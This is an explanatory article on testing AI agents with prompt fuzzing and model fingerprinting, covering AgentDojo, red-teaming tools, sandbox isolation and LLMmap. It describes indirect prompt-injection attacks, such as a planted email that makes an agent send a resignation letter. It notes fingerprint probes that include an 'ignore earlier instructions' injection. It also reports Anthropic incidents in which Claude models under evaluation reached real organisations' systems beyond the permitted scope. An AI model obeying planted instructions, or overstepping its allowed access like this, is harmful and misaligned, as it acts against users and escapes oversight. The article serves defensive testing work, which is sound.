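# Prompt fuzzing and model fingerprinting for testing the resilience of AI agents

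## Agents, injected instructions and the two testing methods

Prompt fuzzing and model fingerprinting are two methods for testing AI agents. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools (functions that read mail, search the web or run a program), reading what they return and choosing its next step. In prompt fuzzing, a program generates many varied inputs, runs the agent on them and uses the results to choose the next ones. In model fingerprinting, a tester uses an agent's answers or actions to identify which language model it runs on. Both methods come from computer security, where testers used earlier versions on operating systems.

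### One request through an email assistant

When a user asks an email assistant to write an out-of-office reply, the software around the model, called its harness, combines the request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the whole text to the model. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the loop that follows in OpenAI's coding agent and says the same loop is at the heart of every AI agent. The model produces either a final message or a request for a tool call. Here it requests the tool that lists recent emails. The harness runs the call, appends the result to the earlier text and queries the model again. The model may then ask to open an email and later to save a draft, and the text grows with each step. The harness stops when the model produces a message for the user without requesting another tool. The ordered record of messages, tool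 calls, results and effects is the run's trajectory.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration attack that an automated attacker found while the company was testing its own browser agent. An email planted in the user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email while doing this, treated its text as an order and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

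This can happen because the email arrives as a tool result, which the harness puts into the same running text as the user's request. Codex attaches roles to the items in that text to indicate how much weight each should have, but these are hints that the model may not follow. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the weakness to language models operating directly on text, with no formal way to tell instructions from data. The harness also sends the accumulated history with every query, so an instruction that had no effect at the third step is still in the model's input at the thirtieth, unless the harness has condensed the conversation.

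An indirect prompt injection is an instruction planted in material the agent reads, to divert it from the user's task. The term appears in the subtitle of *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023). In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction to the agent as a user. The injection task is the unwanted action that a test injection is meant to cause, here the resignation letter.

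### Resilience is not refusal

Resilience is an agent's ability to finish the user's task and avoid harmful actions when its inputs are hostile or faulty. In the resignation episode, the agent failed to finish the task and took a harmful action.

This differs from refusing harmful requests, which is what people usually test in a chatbot. A chatbot that declines to give instructions for a weapon is responding to the content of the request. Content is of little help to the email assistant, because a user may want to resign by email. Debenedetti and colleagues have a clearer example in their travel tests, where one user task is to book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London and one injection task is to book the most expensive hotel in Paris. Both are ordinary bookings, and only the origin of the second makes it an attack. An agent could refuse every dangerous request a tester can think of and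 still book the room in Paris. An agent that stops working whenever an email looks suspicious also fails, because it will write few of the out-of-office replies its user wants.

Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that injections rarely succeeded when the injected task was conspicuously sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code. Refusal training may well protect an agent against these injections, but it doesn't help when the injected task looks ordinary, such as booking an expensive hotel.

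The word "faulty" in the definition covers problems that arise without an attacker. OWASP's *AI security testing*, guidance from a software security organisation, recommends that testers also check how agents handle tool errors, half-finished tasks and a full context window (the text a model can take in at once).

### What an attacker controls and what a tester sees

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGrey*, a fuzzing system for agents, assume an attacker who cannot touch the agent itself but controls things outside it that the agent will read. The main openings look like this for an email assistant:

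| Input | How an outsider reaches it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User messages | Writes to an agent that takes requests from strangers | A hostile customer writes to a firm's support assistant |
| Retrieved content | Sends an email, publishes a page or edits a shared document | The planted resignation email |
| Tool results | Runs or compromises the service behind a tool | A calendar service returns an instruction along with the appointments |
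| Third-party skills and plugins | Publishes an extension on a marketplace | An inbox-sorting skill contains an extra, hidden step |
| Memory | Gets a false note into what the agent stores between sessions | A stored "preference" redirects later invoices |

When several agents work together, OWASP also counts the messages between them as an opening. The openings also differ in how an attack unfolds over time. Zhang and colleagues describe a security scanner, connected to a coding agent through a third-party server, that returns accurate warnings until the user trusts it, then returns an instruction to leak a secret file. A check at installation would find nothing wrong. Poisoned memory can act long after the session in which the attacker planted it. Zhang and colleagues test only single sessions and leave out memory.

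The two testing methods differ in what the tester can see, not in what the attacker can reach. In black-box testing, the tester sees only the inputs, such as the request and the planted email, and the outputs, such as a reply or a sent message. In grey-box testing, the tester also records part of the run, such as the sequence of tool calls. For example, the assistant might write the out-of-office reply correctly in two runs. In the first, it ignores the planted email. In the second, it looks up the chief executive's address and opens a new message before returning to its task. The two runs look identical in black-box testing, but the tool calls show that the injection nearly worked in the second, so a tester would want to try variants of it.

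OpenAI gives its automated attacker more information than this, including the target agent's full reasoning and action trace, which the company does not disclose to outside users. The operator of a website that the agent visits sees less, only the agent's requests and the answers it submits.

### Fuzzing, from crashing programs to misled agents

Fuzzing began as a student project in 1988. Miller (2008), in his *Foreword for Fuzz Testing Book*, recalls being logged on to his office computer over a telephone line one night that year when a thunderstorm put noise on the line, and the stray characters crashed common Unix programs that he had thought were reliable. He then asked his students to write a generator of random characters, feed its output to as many utilities as possible and find out what broke them. The generator had to record and replay its characters so that the students could reproduce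 a crash and trace its cause. Three groups tried, and only Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So managed to crash any programs. The paper they wrote with Miller, *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, reports crashes in 25–33% of the utility programs on every version of Unix they tested.

Testing specialists objected that the method had no formal model behind it. Miller answered that he and his students were "just trying to find bugs", and that fuzzing was never meant to replace more systematic testing. His answer still applies, because fuzzing can prove that a failure exists but gives much weaker evidence that a system has none.

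Later fuzzers were less random. They start from an input, called a seed, and make a change to it, called a mutation, to produce a new test input. A grey-box fuzzer for ordinary software also records which branches of the program's code each input reaches. If an input reaches a branch that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a new seed, on the assumption that newly reached code means new behaviour. Zhang and colleagues credit OSS-Fuzz, a service that runs such fuzzers on open-source projects, with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects.

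Much of this technique doesn't work on agents. Changing a few characters in a file may crash a program, but a model will probably ignore a garbled sentence in an email. Agents take natural language, so a useful mutation has to produce text that still makes sense. Preferably, the text should also relate to the user's request, since models now tend to recognise and disregard unrelated instructions.

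Code coverage also loses most of its value. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that reads a file in one run and overwrites it in another. The two runs execute much the same code around the model and differ in which tool the model chose. A fuzzer that tracked only code branches would treat the two runs as the same, so the researchers used the sequence of tool calls instead.

Miller's students could detect a failure by seeing that a program had crashed or hung. An agent that sends a resignation letter does not crash, and every tool reports success. The tester therefore needs a success check, a rule, program or model that decides whether the attack worked (the fuzzing literature calls it an oracle). Somebody has to write one for each injection task. Even with a good check, a single run is weak evidence, because the same input can divert an agent on one run and not on the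 next. OWASP therefore asks testers to report rates instead of a single pass or fail. The usual figure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked, which can be interpreted only alongside its unit, the number of attempts and the success check.

### Fingerprinting, from operating systems to models

The other method comes from network scanning. In *Remote OS detection via TCP/IP Stack FingerPrinting*, Fyodor (1998) explained how his scanner Nmap could identify a remote computer's operating system from its replies to network packets. This was useful, he argued, because many security holes exist only in particular versions, and a failed attempt to exploit one is likely to crash the service, so a tester may get only one try. Testers could not rely on the banner that many machines displayed to identify their operating system, because administrators were switching banners off and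 a false one was very easy to set up.

Fyodor instead looked for differences among systems and wrote a probe for each one. One probe sends a packet that should go unanswered under the official standard, but Windows and several other systems answered it. Each difference rules out some systems, and enough of them together identify a version. The basic method has changed little. According to Nmap's *OS Detection*, the current scanner runs dozens of tests and compares the results with a database of more than 2,600 known fingerprints. This is active fingerprinting; in passive fingerprinting, as described in the Nmap documentation, the observer sends nothing and relies on whatever communication happens.

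A probe is a question or task that reveals which model an agent uses. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked four models, 20 times each, to choose one African animal from a list of six. GPT-5.6-Luna always chose the giraffe, and Kimi-K2.6 always chose the lion. Claude-Sonnet-5 chose the elephant in 18 trials and the giraffe in two. When they asked instead which animal was the most iconic symbol of Africa, all four models chose the lion in all 20 trials, so the question could not distinguish them.

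Claude-Sonnet-5's two giraffes show a limit of the analogy with operating systems. An operating system tends to answer a given packet the same way, but a model samples its words at random, so Yan and colleagues record how often each model gives each answer. A model's replies also depend on how it is deployed. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), who named their tool *LLMmap* after Nmap, point out that developers customise models with hidden instructions and wrap them in further software, neither of which is visible to the person sending the probes.

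A model fingerprint is a pattern of naturally occurring behaviour that distinguishes one model from others. Testers can match it against a reference collection in two ways. In closed-set identification, they choose only among known models, so there is always a best match. Open-set identification also allows the answer "none of these", which matters when new models appear every month. Testers can use either method to detect model substitution, where a provider serves a different model from the one it advertises.

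Watermarks and ownership marks resemble fingerprints, but somebody has to embed them deliberately. To mark a model as its own, a developer trains it further before release so that certain trigger questions produce a recognisable response, and can later put those questions to a suspect model. A text watermark biases the choice of words so that a detector can recognise the output as machine-written. Both require control over the model's training or text generation, which a tester examining somebody else's agent doesn't have. The terms can be confusing because Pasquini and colleagues call one ownership technique "watermark-based fingerprinting". A fingerprint as defined above needs no cooperation from the developer, but it shows only a statistical likeness, while a good ownership mark can come closer to proof.

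### AgentDojo, a common test bed

Many results on prompt injection come from one test bed, AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates four environments: a bank, a travel agency, the messaging service Slack, and an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud storage. Each has invented data and tools that read or change it. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, and the researchers paired every task of one kind with every task of the other in the same environment. The workspace, for example, had 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which made 240 of the 629 test cases. The injected text appears where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as in the body of an email that the agent must open to do its job.

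After each run, short programs check the state of the environment, for example whether the agent added the right appointment or whether money left the account. The researchers preferred these programs to a language model judge because an injection that can hijack the agent might also hijack the judge.

The programs produce two kinds of score, task completion and attack success. Task completion is the share of user tasks that the agent finishes, and testers measure it both with and without attacks. Under attack, a case counts only if the agent also did nothing the attacker wanted, so this figure comes closest to resilience as defined above. Attack success is the share of test cases in which the agent carried out the injection task. Either score can mislead when read alone. In the 2024 experiments, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weak models failed at the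 attacker's task as they did at the user's. A low attack success rate can therefore be a sign of incompetence. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to give the agent each injection task as an ordinary request first, to see whether it can do the task.

Researchers still use AgentDojo, though the models they test on it have changed. Zhang and colleagues tested their fuzzer on it, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in all four environments. The test bed has also changed. It now offers more than 900 pairings, and a US government version, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, fixes bugs, drops some poor tasks and adds a terminal environment for attacks that run code. Two AgentDojo scores are comparable only if they come from the same version and the same attacks.

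AgentDojo's users know which model they are running and start with a ready-made set of injection tasks. Someone testing a supplier's agent may have neither advantage. Fingerprinting tries to identify the model, and prompt fuzzing searches for inputs that make it fail.

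## Choosing tools and isolating the test

Before the first run, a tester must decide which part of the system to test, which actions count as harm and how many runs the budget allows. The choice of tool depends on these decisions, because the common tools differ in how much of an agent they can test.

### Model, application or agent

A tester could send prompts straight to the email assistant's language model, type them into the assistant's chat window, or plant an email in an inbox for the assistant to find. Testing the model alone is simplest, but it leaves out the harness, the tools and any filters the developer has added. OWASP tells testers to use the production model version, prompts, tools and permissions, and to send attacks through the system's own programming interface so that the same filters apply as in production.

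Testing through the chat window includes the filters, but if the tester pastes in a hostile email and asks for a summary, the text arrives as part of the user's message instead of as a tool result. The harness may treat the two differently, so the test can overstate or understate the danger. For agents that search a document store, OWASP recommends putting the hostile document through the real ingestion process and confirming that a search returns it before checking whether the model obeys it. Otherwise the tester can't tell whether the agent resisted the injection or never saw it.

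Some parts of an agent are worth testing without the model. OWASP suggests sending forged tool calls directly to the software that authorises them. If that software accepts a transfer to an unknown account, only the model's refusal can stop a prompt injection that requests one.

### Defining harm and setting a budget

A definition of harm has to be specific enough to check. For example, an agent that shows a customer an order history has leaked data only if the orders belong to someone else. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-Infra-Guard, Tencent's open-source testing toolkit, which looks for four kinds of failure in agents. Leaked secrets and misused tools leave objective evidence, such as a real key or the output of a command. An agent that obeys a planted instruction leaves weaker evidence, usually a marker word it was told to repeat. Unauthorised access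 is the hardest to judge because the tester has to know who was allowed to see what.

A written list of permissions solves much of this problem. Promptfoo, another open-source tool, has a field where testers describe the agent's purpose and restrictions, and its grader uses this description. In an example from its documentation, *How to red team LLM Agents*, an engineer using a company's HR assistant must not be able to look up other people's salaries or addresses.

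OWASP ranks the severity of harms by how independently the agent acts, whether the effect lasts across sessions, whether it can spread to other agents and whether anyone can undo it. By that standard, sending a resignation letter to the chief executive is a more serious failure than leaving it in the drafts folder. OWASP also asks testers to decide in advance how much of the system they will cover, and to report anything they left untested as a finding.

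The budget matters because every exchange with a hosted agent costs money and counts against rate limits. To limit exchanges, AI-Infra-Guard sends at most one light probe when an attack needs a tool that the agent lacks. It begins with mild requests, escalates only after a refusal, and stops looking for a type of failure once it has confirmed one instance. Its report includes the total number of exchanges. garak, a scanner from NVIDIA, has a probe for agents that makes up to five attempts per tool by default and also stops on success.

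Stopping at the first success finds a weakness in fewer runs, but it can't produce the rates that OWASP asks for, so a tester should keep part of the budget for repeating inputs. Running 40 inputs ten times each takes 400 agent runs, with a model call at every step.

### What the tools send and what they see

garak, PyRIT, Promptfoo and AI-Infra-Guard all send hostile prompts and record the answers. They differ mainly in what else they can observe.

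NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* calls garak "nmap for LLMs", although it searches for weaknesses and doesn't try to identify the model. Its probe for agents, Agent Breaker, reads a list of the agent's tools from a file or, if there is none, asks the agent. An attacking model then looks for a weakness in each tool and writes an attack on it. Each attempt starts a new conversation and draws on earlier failures. Another model call judges success from the agent's reply, and garak counts a partial success as a success if the judge is confident enough. The judge has no access to the tools, so it could pass an agent that sent the resignation letter without saying so, or fail one that falsely claimed to have sent it.

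AI-Infra-Guard also works by conversation. Its attacking agent has a single tool, which sends a message and returns the reply, and adapters connect it to agents on commercial platforms or at a web address. To get firmer evidence from the replies, AI-Infra-Guard uses canary tokens, which are distinctive strings that the tester places on a web page under their control. If the string appears in the tested agent's reply, that agent has almost certainly fetched the page. For indirect prompt injection, however, Yang and colleagues put the supposed document inside the chat message, which is the shortcut that OWASP advises against. Their report dates from June. In August, Tencent rebuilt the part of the agent-testing module that varies the attacks, according to its *AI-Infra-Guard v4.6.0* (2026).

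The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (June 2026) reported that PyRIT, Microsoft's Python Risk Identification Toolkit, tests a model's behaviour but does not itself run agents or their tools. It sends prepared or generated prompts, over one turn or many, and scores the text that comes back. Any memory, role or permission in such a test exists only in the wording of the prompt. In the report's example of memory poisoning, a script makes false claims to GPT-4 about its earlier instructions and checks whether the model rejects them. This tests how easily the model accepts a false claim, without touching any stored memory. PyRIT can also ask an agent to misuse a payment tool, but it records only the agent's answer, not whether a payment went out. To see what the agent did, testers have to connect PyRIT to the agent's own records. Microsoft has released a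 newer version since the evaluation, so some of these limits may have changed.

Promptfoo can collect the most information about an agent, provided the agent's developer cooperates. It sends attacks to the agent's web address or calls one component, such as the planning step, directly from the agent's code. It also collects traces, which are timed records of the agent's internal steps, if the developer has set up the agent to emit them. It can then distinguish an agent that refused from one that claimed to refuse but called the forbidden tool anyway. Without traces of the tool calls, it must rely almost entirely on the final answer.

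Once a tester turns on tracing for these attacks, Promptfoo by default passes a summary of each trace to the model that writes the next attack. The summary may include, for example, which filter blocked the last attempt. An outsider would rarely have this information, so the documentation recommends turning the feature off for a first black-box pass. A tester who overlooks the setting will measure resistance to a better-informed attacker than intended.

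Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compares 16 products, lists the current releases, and reports that Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI.

| Tool | What it sends | What it observes | Does it run a real agent? | Latest release on 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak (Agent Breaker) | Attacks written for each tool, in new conversations | Replies | No, it talks to one the tester supplies | v0.17.1, 16 October |
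| PyRIT | Prepared or generated prompts, over one or many turns | Replies | No, it tests the model's responses | v1.1.0, 4 September |
| Promptfoo | Generated attacks on the whole agent or one component | Replies, plus tool calls if the agent emits traces | It can call the tester's agent or run parts of its code | 0.125.1, 25 October |
| AI-Infra-Guard (agent module) | Chat messages that escalate after refusals | Replies, including canary tokens | No, it talks to one already deployed | v4.6.9, 5 November |

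For a supplier's agent that the tester can reach only by chat, garak and AI-Infra-Guard are the natural choices. For an agent built by the tester's own organisation, the traces are a good reason to use Promptfoo. With any of these tools, a tester who controls the agent's accounts can also check the sent-mail folder after each run, which is better evidence than the agent's description of what it did. The tester may have to build a way to deliver a hostile email to the inbox. OWASP suggests a dedicated testing interface that sends the attack along the same path as ordinary untrusted data.

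### Isolating the agent

If the email assistant has access to a real account, a successful attack will make it send a real resignation letter. The tester therefore has to prevent harmful actions from having effects outside the test.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes what can happen when isolation fails. Anthropic was measuring the hacking ability of its Claude models in environments built by an outside firm, Irregular. During these tests, the models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

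The environments should have had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration left one open, and neither company knew. In the prompt, the models were told that they had no internet access and were given no limits on where they could search for their target. In one exercise, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website. Nobody had properly checked every path to the internet before the tests began, and nobody was monitoring the logs in real time. Anthropic discovered the incidents only when it reviewed 141,006 past runs, and the two organisations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed anything.

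That review missed a set of transcripts in which Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic also revised its July view that the incidents were mainly operational failures, and now considers the models' biased reasoning and recklessness serious problems too. But it still believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

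Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concludes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a list of precautions. Testing an email assistant is much less dangerous than testing a model told to break into computers, but most of the precautions still apply.

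The environment should block all network access by default, except the connection to the model, and the keys for that connection should stay outside the environment. Anthropic wants evaluators to verify this before every evaluation. For agents that browse the web, a tester can provide stored copies of pages and, if a test needs a canary token, allow access to the one address that holds it. The testing tool needs protection too, and Agent Security Index warns against exposing AI-Infra-Guard's web platform to the public because it has no authentication.

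Simulated accounts and fake credentials limit the damage if the network block fails. The assistant gets a mailbox with invented colleagues, and keys that don't work on any real service. If each fake key is unique, the tester can search the logs for it and see where it leaked. The tester can still follow OWASP's advice to copy the production configuration by keeping the same tools and permissions and replacing only the data and services behind them.

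Anthropic also recommends stating the limits of the exercise in the prompt, as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim about the environment. That suits a hacking exercise, but it can spoil an injection test. If the tester tells the email assistant never to write to the chief executive, the prompt contains a defence that the production version lacks, and the assistant will look safer than it is. In an injection test, it is better to enforce the limits through the network and the accounts and leave the agent's instructions unchanged.

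Each run should also start from the same state. Garak opens a new conversation for every attempt, but that doesn't remove a hostile email from the inbox or a false note from the agent's memory. If either survives, the next run tests two attacks and the tester can't tell which one worked. Deleting the email may not be enough, because a search index or cache can keep a copy. OWASP has a separate test for such leftover copies, since production systems can keep them too. Restoring a saved copy of the whole environment, including the index and the memory, is safer than cleaning up item by item.

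The tester should then run the user's task without any attack to check that the assistant can do its job in the simulated office. If it can't, the tester will learn little from a later failure. This run is also a safety precaution, because Anthropic found that agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task is impossible, which makes them more likely to leave the permitted area.

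Full logs should contain the prompt, every tool call with its arguments and result, the network traffic, the final state of the accounts, and the versions of the model and the harness. Without these records, the tester can't reproduce a failure or discover one that the success check missed. Promptfoo's documentation warns that a narrow filter on the traces can hide evidence a grader needs. OWASP adds that testers should check that the agent can't suppress or alter its own logs. Logs read weeks later don't prevent harm, so Anthropic now wants a monitor that follows each run as it happens and, if the model leaves the permitted scope, ends the run and alerts a person.

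### What the guidance covers

OWASP's guidance includes fuzzing, though mostly under other names. In its procedure for prompt injection, testers vary each attack, for example with synonyms, encodings or format changes, to see whether the variants get past the filters. It also recommends sending malformed, oversized or hostile documents through every route an agent uses to accept files. But OWASP gives limited weight to whether an agent resists variants. Tools for producing them are widely available, so resisting them mainly shows that the agent can stop casual attackers. Where the possible harm is severe, OWASP expects a system to withstand attackers who make a deliberate effort.

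The same procedure sets no numerical pass mark. A test fails if the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is, and OWASP tells testers to assume that attackers already know the inputs. It also warns against dismissing a rare result if its consequences would be severe. This advice is sensible, but without a pass mark, two companies could get the same attack success rate from the same agent and disagree on whether it passed. The 0.7 threshold in garak's settings can't serve as a pass mark because it refers to the judge's confidence in a single verdict.

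The Cloud Security Alliance rated PyRIT's support for agent testing at 80% at the prompt level and 40% at the whole-system level. These figures describe how much of the testing work PyRIT supports, not how many of an agent's weaknesses it would find. The evaluation was a joint project with OWASP's AI Exchange, so it isn't an independent assessment of OWASP's approach. Agent Security Index states that it has no laboratory results yet and compares only published facts.

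OWASP's steps for testing agents offer even less help with fingerprinting. They list a substituted model as a test scenario but don't explain how to find out which model is running. The Cloud Security Alliance didn't need to identify the model because it set up the GPT-4 connections itself.

Someone testing another developer's agent could start with the *Fuzz AI Files*, lists of ready-made questions for ZAP, an open-source web security scanner. Some questions are about the model's family, number of layers or training settings, and others are about who developed it. The ZAP project gives no success rates for them. An answer may reveal something the developer wanted to keep private, which is a finding, but it is weak evidence of the model's identity. The model may lack the correct information, and the developer can instruct it to give a false answer, just as administrators could change the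 banners that Fyodor did not trust.

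## Identifying an agent's model by asking it questions

Asking an agent which model it runs on may not reveal the exact model. In a test published in November 2026, Yan and colleagues asked 25 recent models "What model are you?" ten times each. Only 20 of the 250 answers (8%) named the exact model.

All 20 exact answers came from Gemini-3.7-Flash and MiniMax-M3, which were right every time. Most of the others were vague. Of all answers, 43.6% gave only the vendor or model family, and 12.8% gave the generation or series. Another 10.4% named the wrong model from the right vendor, and 25.2% named another vendor's model. About three in four answers therefore pointed to the right vendor, but a tester can't tell from an answer alone whether the vendor is right.

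Asking a model repeatedly doesn't confirm its identity, because it can give the same wrong answer each time. Claude-Sonnet-5 called itself GPT-5 in all ten trials, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash called itself gpt-4o-mini in all ten.

Pasquini and colleagues also found in 2024 that few of the models they tested could correctly name themselves, and those that could usually gave only the family. They attributed most of the false answers to training on other models' output, typically OpenAI's. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) classified such errors, which include naming the wrong creator and referring users to another vendor's documentation. In the *STEMMA* (2026) tests, models that misstated their maker mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. An agent's claim to be an OpenAI model is therefore weak evidence that it is one. A claim to be a less famous model may be stronger evidence, since four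 Qwen models in the November test answered "Qwen" in 39 of 40 trials.

Repeated questioning helps a tester only a little more. Bhardwaj and Mishra (2025) automated it in *Invisible Traces*. One model wrote questions designed to extract the target's name, another scored the replies, and the loop continued until the target named a model or the attempts ran out. This method identified the right model in 31.6% of cases.

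### What makes a good question

A model's answer about its name can help identify it even when the answer is wrong. If DeepSeek-V4-Flash always calls itself gpt-4o-mini and few other models do, that answer suggests that the agent uses DeepSeek. LLMmap, the tool built by Pasquini and colleagues, relies on this idea. It compares an agent's answers with those of known models, regardless of whether the answers are true. In the 2024 tests, Phi-3-mini called itself GPT-4 while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answered Phi, so asking for the name was enough to distinguish these two closely related models.

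Pasquini and colleagues looked for questions with two properties. The first is high inter-model discrepancy, which means that the average difference between two models' answers to the same question is large. The second is high intra-model consistency, which means that the average difference between one model's answers is small when it is deployed in different roles, say as a bank's assistant and as a library's. "What's your name?" does badly on consistency because developers often name their assistants. "Who created you?" does better because hidden instructions affect the answer less.

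The researchers assembled about 50 candidate questions, some handwritten and some generated by ChatGPT. They fell into several kinds:

- Questions about the model's identity.
- Questions about its training, such as the size of its training data. Models often invent the answer, but different models invent different ones.
- Requests for something harmful. Most models refuse, each in its own wording, and a developer's instructions rarely change this.
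- Questions with an uncontroversial answer, such as whether climate change is a pressing issue, which safety training makes models answer in a predictable way.
- Odd inputs, such as a greeting that mixes French, English and Spanish.

Some candidate queries also included a direct prompt injection that told the model to ignore its earlier instructions. This makes the answer depend less on how the developer set up the model. Adding the injection to a question about the model's creator raised identification accuracy by 4%, but it had little effect on harmful requests, which models refuse anyway.

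The researchers chose the questions from the candidates with a greedy search. They trained a classifier on the answers to each question alone and kept the question that gave the highest accuracy. Then they tried adding each remaining question, kept the best addition, and repeated this until they had eight. The search can select a question that is weak by itself if it distinguishes models that the other questions do not. Random strings of characters, for instance, identified little on their own but could help in combination.

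Three of the final eight questions contain an injection and a fourth is a harmful request, so an agent's filters or monitoring may well react to them. Pasquini and colleagues ask users of the tool to get explicit permission from the application's owner.

### From eight answers to a match

If a tester asks an email assistant the eight questions, LLMmap first passes each question and each answer through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of 1,024 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. LLMmap then joins each question's list to its answer's list, and a small trained layer compresses the result to 384 numbers. Including the question helps the tool handle paraphrased versions of it.

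A neural network then combines the eight compressed lists into one list of 384 numbers, the agent's signature. The order of the questions doesn't affect the signature. With about eight million parameters, the network is small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

In closed-set identification, a final layer uses the signature to choose among the models the classifier was trained on. The researchers trained the classifier on answers from 42 models, each placed in 75 simulated applications. The applications differed in their hidden instructions and in how randomly the model chose its words. About a fifth also retrieved documents or prompted the model to reason step by step. The researchers tested the classifier on new applications with different settings, so it could not succeed by memorising particular instructions.

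For its open-set version, LLMmap trains the network on pairs of answer sets. The network learns to give similar signatures to two sets from the same model, even in different applications, and dissimilar signatures to sets from different models. To identify an agent's model, LLMmap compares the agent's signature with a database of stored ones and returns the closest entry. It compares them by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A tester can add a new model to the database without retraining the network, by asking the model the same questions in several configurations and averaging the signatures.

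This version can therefore learn new models, but it cannot identify a model as unknown on its own, because some entry is always closest. Pasquini and colleagues built a separate detector to do this. A single cut-off distance was unreliable because typical distances varied from model to model, so the detector uses six statistics of the distances to all the stored signatures, such as the minimum, mean and variance. On ten models not used in training, it distinguished models with a stored signature from those without one 82.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

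### The original results

The closed-set version identified 42 model versions with an average accuracy of 95.35%. The first three questions alone gave about 90%. The main exception was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%. The classifier often confused it with models other developers had fine-tuned from it.

The open-set version reached 91.07% accuracy for models used to train the network. In a harder test, the researchers left one model out of the training, added its signature to the database afterwards and tried to recognise it. Accuracy fell to 81.26%. The second figure is the better guide for testers, who will often have to add models released after the tool.

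These results describe the method as it stood in 2024–25. The newest models tested were from the generation of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and the simulated applications didn't call tools.

Pasquini and colleagues also tried to defend an application against their own tool. Their filter looked for answers that mentioned a model or vendor, or that contained typical refusal phrases, and replaced them with a fixed sentence or with another model's answer. The tool's accuracy fell by more than half, but returned to a level comparable with the original when the researchers switched to other kinds of question. They could identify the model with about 90% accuracy even from ordinary requests, such as asking for a film recommendation, if they sent up to 30 of them and retrained the classifier on the answers. A developer can hardly block such requests without making the application useless.

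### Adding ordinary conversation

Ordinary answers also carry a fingerprint, so a tester can combine them with answers to special questions. Bhardwaj and Mishra tested this hybrid approach on 14 models in 1,000 simulated applications. They retrained LLMmap on their own data and trained a second classifier on the models' responses to 5,000 everyday prompts. The second classifier was passive and needed only the output. Each classifier assigned a probability to every candidate model, and the researchers took a weighted average of the two.

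LLMmap alone identified 71.8% of the models with one sample and only slightly more, 74.4%, with ten. The passive classifier alone improved from 70.8% to 79.4%. Together, the two identified 86.5% with ten samples, and adding the automated loop that tried to extract the model's name did not improve that result.

LLMmap's 74.4% in Bhardwaj and Mishra's experiment is not directly comparable with its 95.35% in the original test, because they used different models and wrote their own hidden instructions where the originals were unpublished. The comparison within their experiment is more useful and favours collecting some of the agent's normal replies as well as asking special questions. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) also supports using conversations, from which it identified the underlying model with 98% accuracy. It distinguished even GPT-OSS-20B from GPT-OSS-120B,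 two sizes of the same model, 95% of the time.

Bhardwaj and Mishra also point out that any such method is weaker when an application uses more than one model. The application may send simple requests to a small, cheap model and difficult ones to a larger model, or pass one model's output through another. LLMmap's eight answers could then come from several models, but the tool would still return only one name.

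### LLMmap on agents with tools

An agent's reply can include tool output and follow a format the developer chose, so it may carry less of the model's own style than a chatbot's reply. *From Lab to Wild* (Siposova, 2026) tested whether LLMmap still works under these conditions. Siposova works for Lasso Security, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

Her test used three applications: a customer-service chatbot, an email assistant and a research assistant that searches the web and a document store. Each ran on 13 models in turn, which gave 39 trials in each of four configurations. She used the open-set version of LLMmap, with a database of about 52 models. The models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and six versions of Llama 3, were already old when she published the results in May 2026.

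| Configuration | What the model received | Exact model identified | Exact model, or at least the right family or vendor | Right model among the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | Only the questions, with no agent around it | 61.54% | 87.18% | 87.18% |
| Default agent | The application's normal instructions and tools | 51.28% | 87.18% | 76.92% |
| German agent | Tools, and an instruction to reply only in German | 38.46% | 58.97% | 61.54% |
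| Restrictive agent | Instructions to refuse to identify itself, keep to a rigid format and call a tool on every turn | 17.95% | 48.72% | 35.90% |

The figures fall steadily down the table, but with 39 trials per configuration, some of the differences could be due to chance. An overall test showed that the four configurations were very unlikely to share the same success rate. Siposova then compared them in pairs and applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, a stricter standard of evidence used because one of several comparisons may look significant by chance. Only two differences remained significant. The restrictive agent was harder to identify than the bare model (p ≈ 0.001) and the default agent (p ≈ 0.022).

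The drop from the bare model to the German agent was significant before correction (p = 0.035) but not after. The drop from the bare model to the default agent was not significant even before correction. The experiment therefore shows that sufficiently restrictive instructions can make a model harder to identify, as Pasquini and colleagues had already warned. It doesn't show that putting a model inside an ordinary agent has the same effect.

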